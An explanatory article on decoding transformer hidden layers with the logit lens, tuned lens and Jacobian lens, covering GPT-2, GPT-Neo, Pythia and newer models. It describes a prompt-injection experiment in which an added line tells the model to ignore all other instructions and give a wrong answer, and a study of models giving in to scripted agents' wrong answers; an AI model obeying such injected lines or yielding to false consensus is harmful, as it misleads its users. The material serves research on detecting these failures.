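# Decoding the Intermediate Layers of Transformers: The Logit Lens, the Tuned Lens and Their Successors

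## How can a prediction be read from the middle of a language model?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a stack of similar layers. Ordinarily, only the last layer's output is turned into a prediction. Layer-by-layer decoding also turns an earlier layer's output into a prediction, so that researchers can inspect what the network has computed by that point. The simplest such method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post about OpenAI's model GPT-2. Later methods, including the tuned lens of 2023 and the Jacobian lens of 2026, keep the basic idea but change how a hidden layer's output is mapped to words.

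Such readouts are interesting partly because the middle of a network can hold information that its finished text leaves out. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports finding facts in them that a model had explicit instructions not to reveal.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 numbers. This first vector is called the embedding, written h_0.

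Each layer then changes the vector at every position in two steps. The first step, the attention sublayer, is the only one that moves information between token positions. For a given position, each of its several attention heads assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The heads cannot use later positions, because the model has to predict the tokens there. The second step, the feed-forward sublayer, handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second learned matrix.

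Neither sublayer replaces the vector that it receives. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on. If a_l is the output of the attention sublayer in layer l and f_l that of the feed-forward sublayer, then the hidden state after layer l is

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

and, for a model with L layers, the last hidden state is the embedding plus everything that any sublayer has added:

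h_L = h_0 + a_1 + f_1 + a_2 + f_2 + … + a_L + f_L

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. All layers take their input from it and add their output to it, so whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The terms are not independent, though, because each sublayer computes its output from the sum so far. Changing a_1 therefore also changes most of the later terms.

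Some models from 2026 no longer keep a single plain sum. DeepSeek (2026) describes a residual stream for its V4 models that has several parallel copies, each of the usual width. At each layer, a matrix mixes the copies, and the layer's output is then added to each copy with a separate weight. Each row and each column of the matrix sums to one, so mixing moves content between copies without changing their total. The total is therefore still a running sum, but each layer's output is added with a weight that depends on the input. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash each have four such copies, according to *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026). A lens for these models needs a rule for combining the copies into one vector.

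Attention residuals, developed by the team behind the Kimi models, depart further from the plain design. The input to each layer is a weighted average of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and each layer has its own learned way of choosing the weights (*Depth Memory*, 2026). A state in the middle of such a network is not a partial version of the final sum. GPT-2 and the other models in the early work on lenses have the plain design, and the definitions below assume it.

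### From the last hidden state to a probability

Three operations turn h_L into a prediction. The first, a final normalisation, brings the vector to a standard scale. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each number by learned amounts. Llama 2 and many later models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

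Next comes the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the normalised vector, number by number, and adding up the products gives that token's score, its logit. In the largest GPT-2 the matrix has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers, about 80 million in all, and it is the same table that supplied the embeddings at the start. Last, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the scores become positive and sum to one. In a single line:

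p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

The model does this computation at every position in the text, predicting the token that follows. To write new text, it takes a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it and runs again.

Multiplying a sum of vectors by W_U gives the same result as multiplying each vector by W_U and adding the results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to write each logit as a sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each feed-forward sublayer. Normalisation makes this slightly inexact because its divisor depends on the whole vector, but the decomposition works if the divisor is held fixed.

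### The logit lens

A hidden state from the middle of the network has the same length as the last one, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the same operations to it:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

This method is called the logit lens. When l is the last layer, p_l is the model's real output. For any earlier layer, p_l is a prediction that the model does not normally compute. The lens needs no training or extra data, only one more matrix multiplication for each state. Applying it to every layer and position gives a grid of predictions, so ten tokens of text in the 48-layer GPT-2 give 480 predictions.

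Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the formula a precise meaning. The last hidden state is h_l plus whatever the remaining layers add. If those additions are set to zero, the model's own output formula becomes the logit lens. A readout at layer 20 is therefore what the model would predict if layers 21 onwards contributed nothing. They add that this interpretation works better for transformers that normalise the input of each sublayer, by far the more common arrangement among leading models, than for the older type that normalises afterwards.

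The result might not have been readable at all. Nostalgebraist imagines a network that performs GPT-2's computation, except that each layer first rotates its vectors in some arbitrary way. This network would lose no information, but W_U would turn its middle states into nonsense, because the directions it used to store information would no longer match the matrix's rows. The residual design makes such rotations less likely. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so directions stay the same by default, and the network would have to learn any rotation. Nostalgebraist also points to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, which favours many small changes spread over the layers.

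These are reasons to expect some continuity, but they don't guarantee it. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts it, the logit lens assumes that a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. This assumption holds well enough in GPT-2 that nostalgebraist found sensible guesses long before the last layer. It doesn't hold well enough in several other models, so Belrose and colleagues train a correcting map for each layer.

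### A worked example, and four ways to measure a readout

Suppose a model has three layers, hidden states of two numbers each, and a vocabulary of three tokens, *Paris*, *London* and *the*. The rows of W_U are (2, 0) for *Paris*, (0, 2) for *London* and (−1, −1) for *the*. We leave out normalisation so that the arithmetic is easy to check by hand. At some position, the hidden states after the three layers are (0.2, 0.3), (0.9, 0.8) and (2, 0.5).

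After layer 1, the logit of *Paris* is 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.6 for *London* and −0.5 for *the*. Raising e to these powers gives 1.49, 1.82 and 0.61, which add up to 3.92. Dividing by that total gives *Paris* a probability of 0.38 and *London* 0.46. The calculation is the same for the other two layers.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (real output) |
|---|---|---|---|
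| Hidden state | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.8) | (2, 0.5) |
| Logits of *Paris*, *London*, *the* | 0.4, 0.6, −0.5 | 1.8, 1.6, −1.7 | 4, 1, −2.5 |
| Probability of *Paris* | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Probability of *London* | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Probability of *the* | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Top-1 token | *London* | *Paris* | *Paris* |
| Rank of *Paris* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy, in nats | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
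| KL divergence from the final output, in nats | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0 |

The additive structure is visible here too. Layer 3 adds the vector (1.1, −0.3) to the stream. Multiplying that vector by W_U gives +2.2 for *Paris*, −0.6 for *London* and −0.8 for *the*, which are exactly the changes in the three logits between the second column and the third.

The lower rows show the measures that researchers use to summarise a readout. The top-1 token, the one with the highest probability, is the easiest to display and the crudest. In the example it switches from *London* to *Paris* at layer 2, when their probabilities are still almost equal, and stays the same at layer 3, where the distribution changes most.

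A token's rank is its place when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable. Rank is more informative than the top-1 token alone because, in a vocabulary of 50,000, it distinguishes a token in third place from one in thirty-thousandth. Nostalgebraist tracks the rank of the token that the model's final output puts first, whether or not that token comes next in the text.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v. It is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. For three tokens, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the layer-1 readout, at 1.01, is close to uniform. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely, so a readout can have low entropy and be wrong.

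KL divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two whole distributions. With p for the model's final output and q for the readout at some layer, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln (p(v) / q(v))

For layer 2 the three terms are about 0.537 for *Paris*, −0.106 for *London* and −0.003 for *the*, which sum to 0.43. The result is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and 0.43 nats is about 0.62 bits. The measure is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In this direction, it grows large when a readout gives little probability to a token to which the final output gives high probability.

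KL divergence is not a true distance between a layer's readout and the output. The commenter Gurkenglas made this point under nostalgebraist's post, and nostalgebraist accepted it. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and swapping the two distributions in the example changes the value from 0.43 to 0.72. It also doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A curve of KL divergence against depth shows how well each layer's readout matches the output, but subtracting two layers' values doesn't measure the step between them.

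### Lenses, probes and interventions

An older way to study hidden states is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is positive. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) explain in *Lenses* that probing a language model means choosing a set of labels in advance and training a separate probe for each layer. A probe may score well because the hidden state contains the property or because the probe has learned to compute it.

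The logit lens has no learned parameters, and its categories are the model's vocabulary, which nobody chose with a hypothesis in mind. The tuned lens learns a map for each layer, but it trains on the model's own final prediction, and Belrose and colleagues argue that training this way does not push it to extract more than the model has learned. Both lenses can only produce predictions over tokens. A property like "this sentence is in the passive" has no token of its own, so a probe is still better suited to detecting it.

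Probes and lenses both read a state without showing whether the model goes on to use it. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, as Lincroft and colleagues point out. Information that later layers depend on may also never appear among the top tokens.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state by replacing that state during a run. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the researcher first runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to *Paris*, and saves the hidden states. The second run uses "The Colosseum is in", which leads to *Rome*. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the state at one layer and one position with the saved state from the Eiffel Tower run, and the remaining layers run as usual. If the output changes to *Paris*, that single state was enough to carry the difference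 between the two prompts. If it stays at *Rome*, the difference lies in some other state.

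## What did the logit lens show in GPT-2, and where did it fail?

Nostalgebraist tried the lens on the 48-layer GPT-2, using a passage from the abstract of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper as input. The grids in *interpreting GPT* have a column for each token and a row for every second layer. Each cell contains the top-1 token, and the cell's colour shows that token's logit.

Many of the early guesses are wrong but plausible. The abstract calls GPT-3 an autoregressive model, and GPT-2's vocabulary splits "autoregressive" after "aut". One early top guess for the rest of the word is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", a neuroscience term. Later layers correctly predict "oregressive". One token earlier, after "GPT-3, an", the early candidates include "enormous" and "massive". Later layers don't always improve on earlier ones. After "175", where the next word is "billion", an early guess of "million"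 changes to a comma, which is also wrong.

From the bottom of the network to the top, the logit lens's output generally goes from nonsense to shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register) to good guesses, though some positions skip a stage. By the middle layers, the model's final top token is usually among the leading candidates, even when it isn't yet first. The logit of the top token tends to rise steadily as the model converges on a guess.

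All of this comes from plots of a few passages. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, saw much the same in a 12-layer GPT-2 given a sentence about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The correct next token typically appeared around the middle layers, and later layers raised its probability. Connecting words, such as the "in" of "figure in" and the "of" of "field of", appeared early and stayed. Kongmanee then gave the model questions along with three or five documents, only one of which contained the answer. When that document was in the middle of the input, it took more layers after the correct token first ranked top for the top prediction to stop changing. So even when the correct token ranks first at a middle layer, later layers can still change the prediction.

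The 2026 post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, by a self-described beginner, ran 60 prompts through the smallest GPT-2 and recorded how highly the logit lens ranked the model's own final choice. The median rank was 43 or better at every layer, out of about 50,000 tokens. But the last step of the computation adds a constant to each token's score regardless of the input, and these constants are larger for common tokens (the correlation with log frequency was 0.66). Subtracting them worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910. Some of the apparent success in the earliest layers is therefore a fixed preference for common tokens.

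### Plasma, loops and the missing input

Nostalgebraist also tested text in which the next token should copy an earlier one. In one example, a sentence says that when people say "plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, and the next begins "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the lens ranked the word poorly until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because "when people say" appears in both sentences and a simple rule of continuing any repetition would have given the answer. A second test used text that repeats itself exactly, as language models sometimes produce when they get stuck in a loop. Readouts from the upper half of the network predicted the repetition, but those from the lower half did not, even after several rounds.

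The "plasma" result illustrates the post's caveat that the lens extracts only some of the information in the hidden states. The model later copied the first "plasma", so it must have kept enough information about it to do so. But at the position where the copy was due, the lens showed no sign of the word in most of the network's layers.

Nostalgebraist's post also claimed that GPT-2 discards its input at once. Before the first layer, a readout roughly returns the input token, because GPT-2's embedding table doubles as W_U. After a single layer, the KL divergence from the final output dropped sharply, then shrank smoothly through the later layers, and the readouts almost never looked like the input again. Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual shift from resembling the input to resembling the output. The post suggested that GPT-2 mostly works on predictions from the start because each position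 has to end up as a prediction of the next token, so every layer used to hold the current token leaves fewer layers for producing the next one.

The sudden change at the first layer also fit poorly with nostalgebraist's own explanation of why the lens works, because residual connections and weight decay should both produce smooth change. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights, so a change of size 1 in one layer adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total.

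Part of the jump came from the choice of measure. KL divergence isn't a distance, so a large drop in divergence from the output doesn't show that the state moved far from the input. At two commenters' suggestion, nostalgebraist added plots that compare each layer with the input instead. These still showed a jump after the first layer, but a far smaller one. The rank of the input token also fell quickly, though often only to the hundreds or thousands, which is still fairly high in so large a vocabulary.

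How well a token survived depended on context, since three commas in the same passage had very different ranks from layer to layer. The first "plasma" survived strikingly well. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT", from the passage's first mention of GPT-3, survived much less well.

One commenter found the jump unsurprising because an embedding can at best support a guess based on a single word, and the first layer is where the model first takes the preceding words into account. This seems right, but it explains why the prediction improves, not what happens to the input token. The token could rank poorly under the lens even if the hidden state still encodes it, because the information could lie along directions that matter little to W_U. Another commenter proposed testing this by training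 a linear map at each layer to reconstruct the input token from the hidden state. Nostalgebraist liked the idea but did not report a result.

A commenter noted that a paper on BERT, Google's earlier transformer that fills in missing words, had applied the output layer to all the hidden layers a few months before nostalgebraist's post.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

A real model soon behaved somewhat like the network nostalgebraist had imagined, whose layers were rotated so that W_U could not read them. In May 2021 nostalgebraist released a notebook that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL, from Salesforce, and GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The lens failed to extract anything useful from GPT-Neo.

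The notebook therefore introduced a variant that keeps the model's last layer:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l + F_L(h_l)))

Here F_L(h_l) is what the last layer adds when it receives h_l as its input. The ordinary logit lens skips every layer after l, whereas this version still applies the last one. Nostalgebraist wrote that this helps dramatically with some models. But when Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the readouts were not interpretable before layer 21 of 32, even with the last layer kept.

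The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and Meta's OPT. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, the top-1 token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token almost never shows up. Repeating the input is arguably a worse problem than producing nonsense, because the output looks orderly and a researcher expecting a prediction could easily misread it.

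These models normalise the input of each sublayer, as GPT-2 does, so the order of normalisation doesn't explain the difference. Belrose and colleagues instead point to representational drift, in which the directions a model uses to store the same information change from layer to layer.

They also measured the lens's bias. They averaged one layer's readouts over a large sample of text to get a mean probability for each token, then did the same with the model's real output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match, even if individual readouts were often wrong. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits. The same measure between the final outputs of two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

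Such a large bias is a problem for reading the sequence of readouts as a guess that the model revises in response to evidence, because a rational reasoner's estimates shouldn't move in a direction that an observer can predict in advance. Belrose and colleagues note that someone who knew which tokens the lens always underrates could bet on them at the lens's odds and expect to profit indefinitely. Some of the change between layers is therefore a fixed correction that doesn't depend on the particular text.

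In 2023, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to show that when a prompt's examples contain wrong answers, predictions from earlier layers are often more accurate than the final one. According to Belrose and colleagues, this method could not be applied to BLOOM or GPT-Neo because the logit lens's readouts from those models were too poor.

### Claude, Qwen, Gemma and Llama

Wang (2025) notes that existing logit lens tools supported little beyond GPT-2 and early versions of Llama, and *LogitLens4LLMs* provides code for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The code reads four points in each layer, including the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers. The toolkit makes the lens easier to run on these newer models, but Wang does not measure the quality of the readouts, and the one worked example uses the older Llama-2-7B.

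There is better evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and compared it with the logit lens on prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 by percentage depth. On a question that requires identifying *Mars* to reach the answer *red*, the logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On a mental arithmetic problem, it showed the intermediate result, nine, and then the answer, seven. On a protein sequence and on a face drawn in text characters, it showed mostly noise until the final layers.

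The logit lens began to show useful intermediate concepts about 62% of the way through the network, and the first third was unreadable with any lens. Gurnee and colleagues also scored the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts, and the logit lens did worse on every set. The gap was modest for multi-step questions and word associations, and much wider for multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. They designed the Jacobian lens, so readers might discount the comparison slightly, but they also call the logit lens very useful in practice.

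Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested four open models with a similar kind of hidden concept. A typical question asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, so the model has to work out the bridge entity, Spain, which nobody mentions. The model first answers alone, and then three scripted agents assert the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Ni and Zou read the hidden state as the model begins its second answer. Their score is the share of cases in which the bridge entity ranks among the top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated entity, averaged over layers they fixed beforehand.

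For Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, these were eight of the nine layers immediately before the last, and the logit lens worked well there as long as the model kept its own answer.

| Gemma-4-E4B-it | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Answered alone | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Other agents agreed with it | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Kept its answer against the others | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gave in to the others | 0.05 | 0.24 |

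When Gemma gave in, the bridge entity almost never appeared in the logit lens's top 100. The contrast was sharper in Qwen3.5-4B, where the logit lens scored 0.06 when the model gave in and the Jacobian lens scored 0.85. The model gave in on only 8% of the 668 questions, or about 50 cases. The Qwen scores come from layers 23 to 30 of 32, well past the 62% depth at which the logit lens became useful in Claude, so that figure shouldn't be carried over to other models.

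The score of 0.00 for the larger Qwen3.6-27B calls for more caution. Ni and Zou chose its layers partly because the Jacobian lens had outperformed the logit lens there on a separate set of questions. Their original rule, which ignored the logit lens, had selected only layer 62 of 64, where the two lenses did equally well.

The result also depends on the cut-off at 100. Without it, the logit lens still ranked the bridge entity above the unrelated one, in Qwen3.6-27B by about as much as the Jacobian lens did and in Gemma by slightly more. The logit lens thus recovered some of the information, but ranked it too low for a researcher scanning the top tokens to notice. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were inconclusive. In preliminary tests with the plain transcript used for the other models, its readouts of the bridge entity stayed below the threshold Ni and Zou set, and the Jacobian lens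 did no better than the logit lens.

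## How does the tuned lens work?

The tuned lens adds one learned step to the logit lens. For each layer, a trained matrix and a trained vector convert the hidden state into the form that the last layer uses. The model's final normalisation and W_U then turn the result into a prediction. The learned step is there because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next, according to the documentation of the method's code library, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*. Belrose and colleagues based the design on their measurements of the hidden states.

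### Drift, outliers and bias

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measures representational drift by comparing the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. A covariance matrix has one row and one column for each number in the hidden state. Its diagonal gives the variance of each number over a large sample of text, and the other entries show how strongly two numbers vary together. The similarity score for two layers is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of their matrices, divided by the size of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Two matrices that differ only in scale score 1, so growth in the hidden states doesn't lower the score.

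Layer 4 of this model introduces two dimensions whose variance is so large that they dominate the matrix. When Belrose and colleagues removed them, they found a smoother pattern, in which similarity fell steadily as the number of layers between two states grew. The last layer often differed sharply from the layers just before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, because training fits W_U only to the last layer's output. The outliers are a second problem, because if W_U's scores depend on an outlier dimension that an earlier layer lacks, that layer gets a poor readout whatever else it contains.

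Covariance measures drift only indirectly, because it describes how hidden states spread out. For example, a cloud of points that is equally wide in all directions has the same covariance after any rotation. A low similarity score therefore shows that the geometry has changed, but a high score doesn't prove that two layers store the same information along the same directions.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's bias towards certain tokens lasted until the end of the network. The bias arises partly because the lens replaces everything the remaining layers add with zero. Suppose the later layers of the toy model with *Paris*, *London* and *the* always add (1, 0), whatever the text. The logit lens omits this vector, so its logit for *Paris* is always 2 too low and its logit for *the* 1 too high. A real network may well rely on such constant additions, in which case zero is an arbitrary choice.

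### The translator

The tuned lens replaces the zero with a learned constant vector, b_l, and corrects for drift with a learned matrix, A_l:

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l and the vector b_l together form the translator for layer l. If the hidden state has d numbers, A_l is a d × d matrix and b_l has length d. If A_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b_l is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

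The toy model shows why a constant is not enough. Its final state was (2, 0.5), which gave *Paris* a probability of 0.95. Suppose a middle layer already holds the same information but stores it rotated by 90 degrees, as (−0.5, 2), and the last layer only rotates it back. The logit lens multiplies (−0.5, 2) by W_U and gets −1 for *Paris*, 4 for *London* and −1.5 for *the*, so it gives *London* a probability of 0.99. The KL divergence from the real output is 4.57 nats, even though the middle layer has all the information in the final state.

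A translator can undo the rotation with the matrix whose rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The first row picks out the second number, 2, and the second row negates the first number, which gives 0.5. The result is (2, 0.5), and the readout gives *Paris* a probability of 0.95.

Adding the constant (2.5, −1.5) would also turn (−0.5, 2) into (2, 0.5), but the same constant has to work for every text. On another text, the final state might be (0.5, 2), which means *London*, and the middle layer would store it as (−2, 0.5).

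| State in the middle layer | Real output | Logit lens | Constant only | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 2) | *Paris*, 0.95 | *London*, 0.99 | *Paris*, 0.95 | *Paris*, 0.95 |
| (−2, 0.5) | *London*, 0.95 | *the*, 0.62 | *Paris*, 0.60 | *London*, 0.95 |

Only the matrix gives the right result for both texts. A real translator needs a single matrix that works reasonably well for millions of states.

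### Training on the model's own predictions

Belrose and colleagues keep the model frozen and adjust A_l and b_l to minimise the average of

D(p ‖ p_l)

over many positions in ordinary text, where p is the model's final distribution and p_l the readout. The final distribution does not change during training, so minimising this divergence amounts to raising the probability that the readout gives to each token, weighted by the probability that the model gives it.

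The tuned lens trains its translators to match the model's final output rather than to predict the token that comes next in the text. Suppose the model gives *Paris* a probability of 0.95 but the text continues with *London*. Training on the text would reward a translator for finding any clue to *London* in the hidden state, including clues that the model never uses. Training on the model's output removes this incentive, because a translator that predicts the text better than the model scores worse than one that copies the model's mistakes. However, the objective still rewards a translator for reaching the final answer by a linear shortcut before the model has computed it. In early layers, where the hidden state contains less useful information, a translator can also rely on its bias term b_l.

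The objective also explains why training reduces the bias. The slope of the loss with respect to each token's logit is p_l(v) − p(v), the lens's probability for that token minus the model's. If every token had its own adjustable constant, training would settle only when this gap averaged zero for every token, making the lens unbiased. But the translator has fewer constants than tokens. In the largest GPT-2, b_l has 1,600 numbers for 50,257 tokens, so it can cancel much of the bias but not all of it. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had significantly lower bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

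Each translator is trained, where possible, on text held out from the model's own training data. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public held-out set, so their translators are trained on the Pile, a large open collection of text. Each translator starts as the identity matrix, so training begins from the logit lens and moves away from it only as far as the data requires. Training takes 250 steps of gradient descent with 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total.

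For the largest GPT-2, one translator has about 2.6 million parameters, and a set for all 48 layers has about 123 million. Learning a new unembedding matrix for every layer would mean training 80 million parameters per layer, or nearly 3.9 billion in total. Belrose and colleagues tried this, but it needed considerably more steps and larger batches, and it often gave worse predictions. They trained a full set of translators in less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors. To save others this training, which the logit lens doesn't need, they published ready-made translators for commonly used models.

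### How much better are the predictions?

Belrose and colleagues mostly report perplexity, which measures how well a readout predicts the real text, with lower values being better. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the readout gave to the token that came next. A readout that always gave that token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

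On 16.4 million tokens of held-out text, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Its perplexity curves for separately trained models also lay closer together than the logit lens's did. The tuned lens also did better on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT. For GPT-Neo, both lenses kept the model's last layer, a change nostalgebraist had introduced to make the logit lens work on that model. Belrose and colleagues tested the 560-million-parameter BLOOM with and without the last layer, and the tuned lens did better both times, so translators and the extra layer fix different problems.

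The tuned lens was guaranteed some advantage over the logit lens, because the logit lens is both the starting point of its training and one of the possible settings. Readable output from models on which the logit lens had failed was not guaranteed, but on the abstract whose logit-lens readouts in GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21, the tuned lens produced sensible guesses in the earlier layers too.

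The tuned lens can also reveal memorised text. Its predictions for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia are very confident from early layers onwards after the model has processed "It was the best of times", the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

### Using a translator on another layer or another model

If drift is gradual, a translator trained for one layer should work almost as well on neighbouring layers. Belrose and colleagues tested this on the largest Pythia model by applying each translator to every other layer and recording how much the prediction loss rose. The increase was small for nearby layers. Across all pairs of layers, it tended to be smaller when the layers' covariance matrices were more similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This is better evidence of drift than the covariances alone, because it links the change in geometry to worse predictions from transferred translators.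 Translators trained on layers with the outlier dimensions also did worse on layers without them than translators transferred in the opposite direction.

Belrose and colleagues then tested translators from Meta's LLaMA 13B on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's own W_U and compared this transferred lens with one trained directly on Vicuna. On conversations between people and AI assistants, they found no significant difference. On text resembling LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the lens trained on Vicuna. A token of English averages roughly four bytes, so the gap is a little over one bit per token, which isn't negligible. Still, the transferred lens substantially outperformed the logit lens. Vicuna was a light fine-tune, though, and the result may not hold for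 a model that has gone through long reinforcement learning.

### Misleading examples, difficult questions and malicious prompts

Because the tuned lens gives better readouts, Belrose and colleagues could repeat earlier logit-lens experiments on more models, including Halawi and colleagues' test of prompts with wrong examples. With the tuned lens, earlier layers also did better than the last layer in the 560-million-parameter BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models. Accuracy after misleading examples peaked at an intermediate layer and fell to chance by the last.

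They also used the lens to estimate how difficult a question is for a model. Their measure, prediction depth, is the number of layers after which the model's top-1 answer stops changing. To check it, they recorded when the answer to each question became fixed during training, using 143 saved copies of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Questions that the model settled late in training also tended to settle late in the network. With the tuned lens, this correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and it was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. The gap was widest on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, where the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

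The most obviously practical application of the tuned lens is detecting prompt injection, an attack in which text inside the input tells the model to abandon its instructions. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia multiple-choice questions from nine tasks. In the attacked version, an added line told the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log-probability that the tuned lens gave to each possible answer, then combined these into one list per prompt, with 144 numbers for four options and 36 layers. They fitted standard outlier detectors only to lists from normal prompts before testing them on attacks.

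The table gives the results for local outlier factor, one of the two detectors. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is a baseline that ignores predictions and measures how far the middle layer's hidden state lies from those of normal prompts.

| Task | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state baseline |
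|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP (do two questions match?) | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 (film review sentiment) | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
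| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO (timing of events) | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens and the baseline, which uses no lens, both score perfectly on the same five tasks. The tuned lens beats the baseline only on ARC-Challenge and loses to it on MC TACO and SciQ. Its lead over the logit lens also depends on the detector. With the other detector, an isolation forest, the logit lens scores between 0.89 and 0.95 on BoolQ, MNLI, QNLI and QQP.

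Belrose and colleagues suggest that detection is nearly perfect where the attack pushes accuracy well below chance. That fits the first four rows but not SST-2, where the attack only reduced accuracy to chance, or MC TACO, where the attack almost destroyed performance and the tuned lens still missed many cases. The test also used a single fixed attack sentence and included no unusual but harmless prompts, so it can't show how often such a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

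### What a linear map cannot absorb

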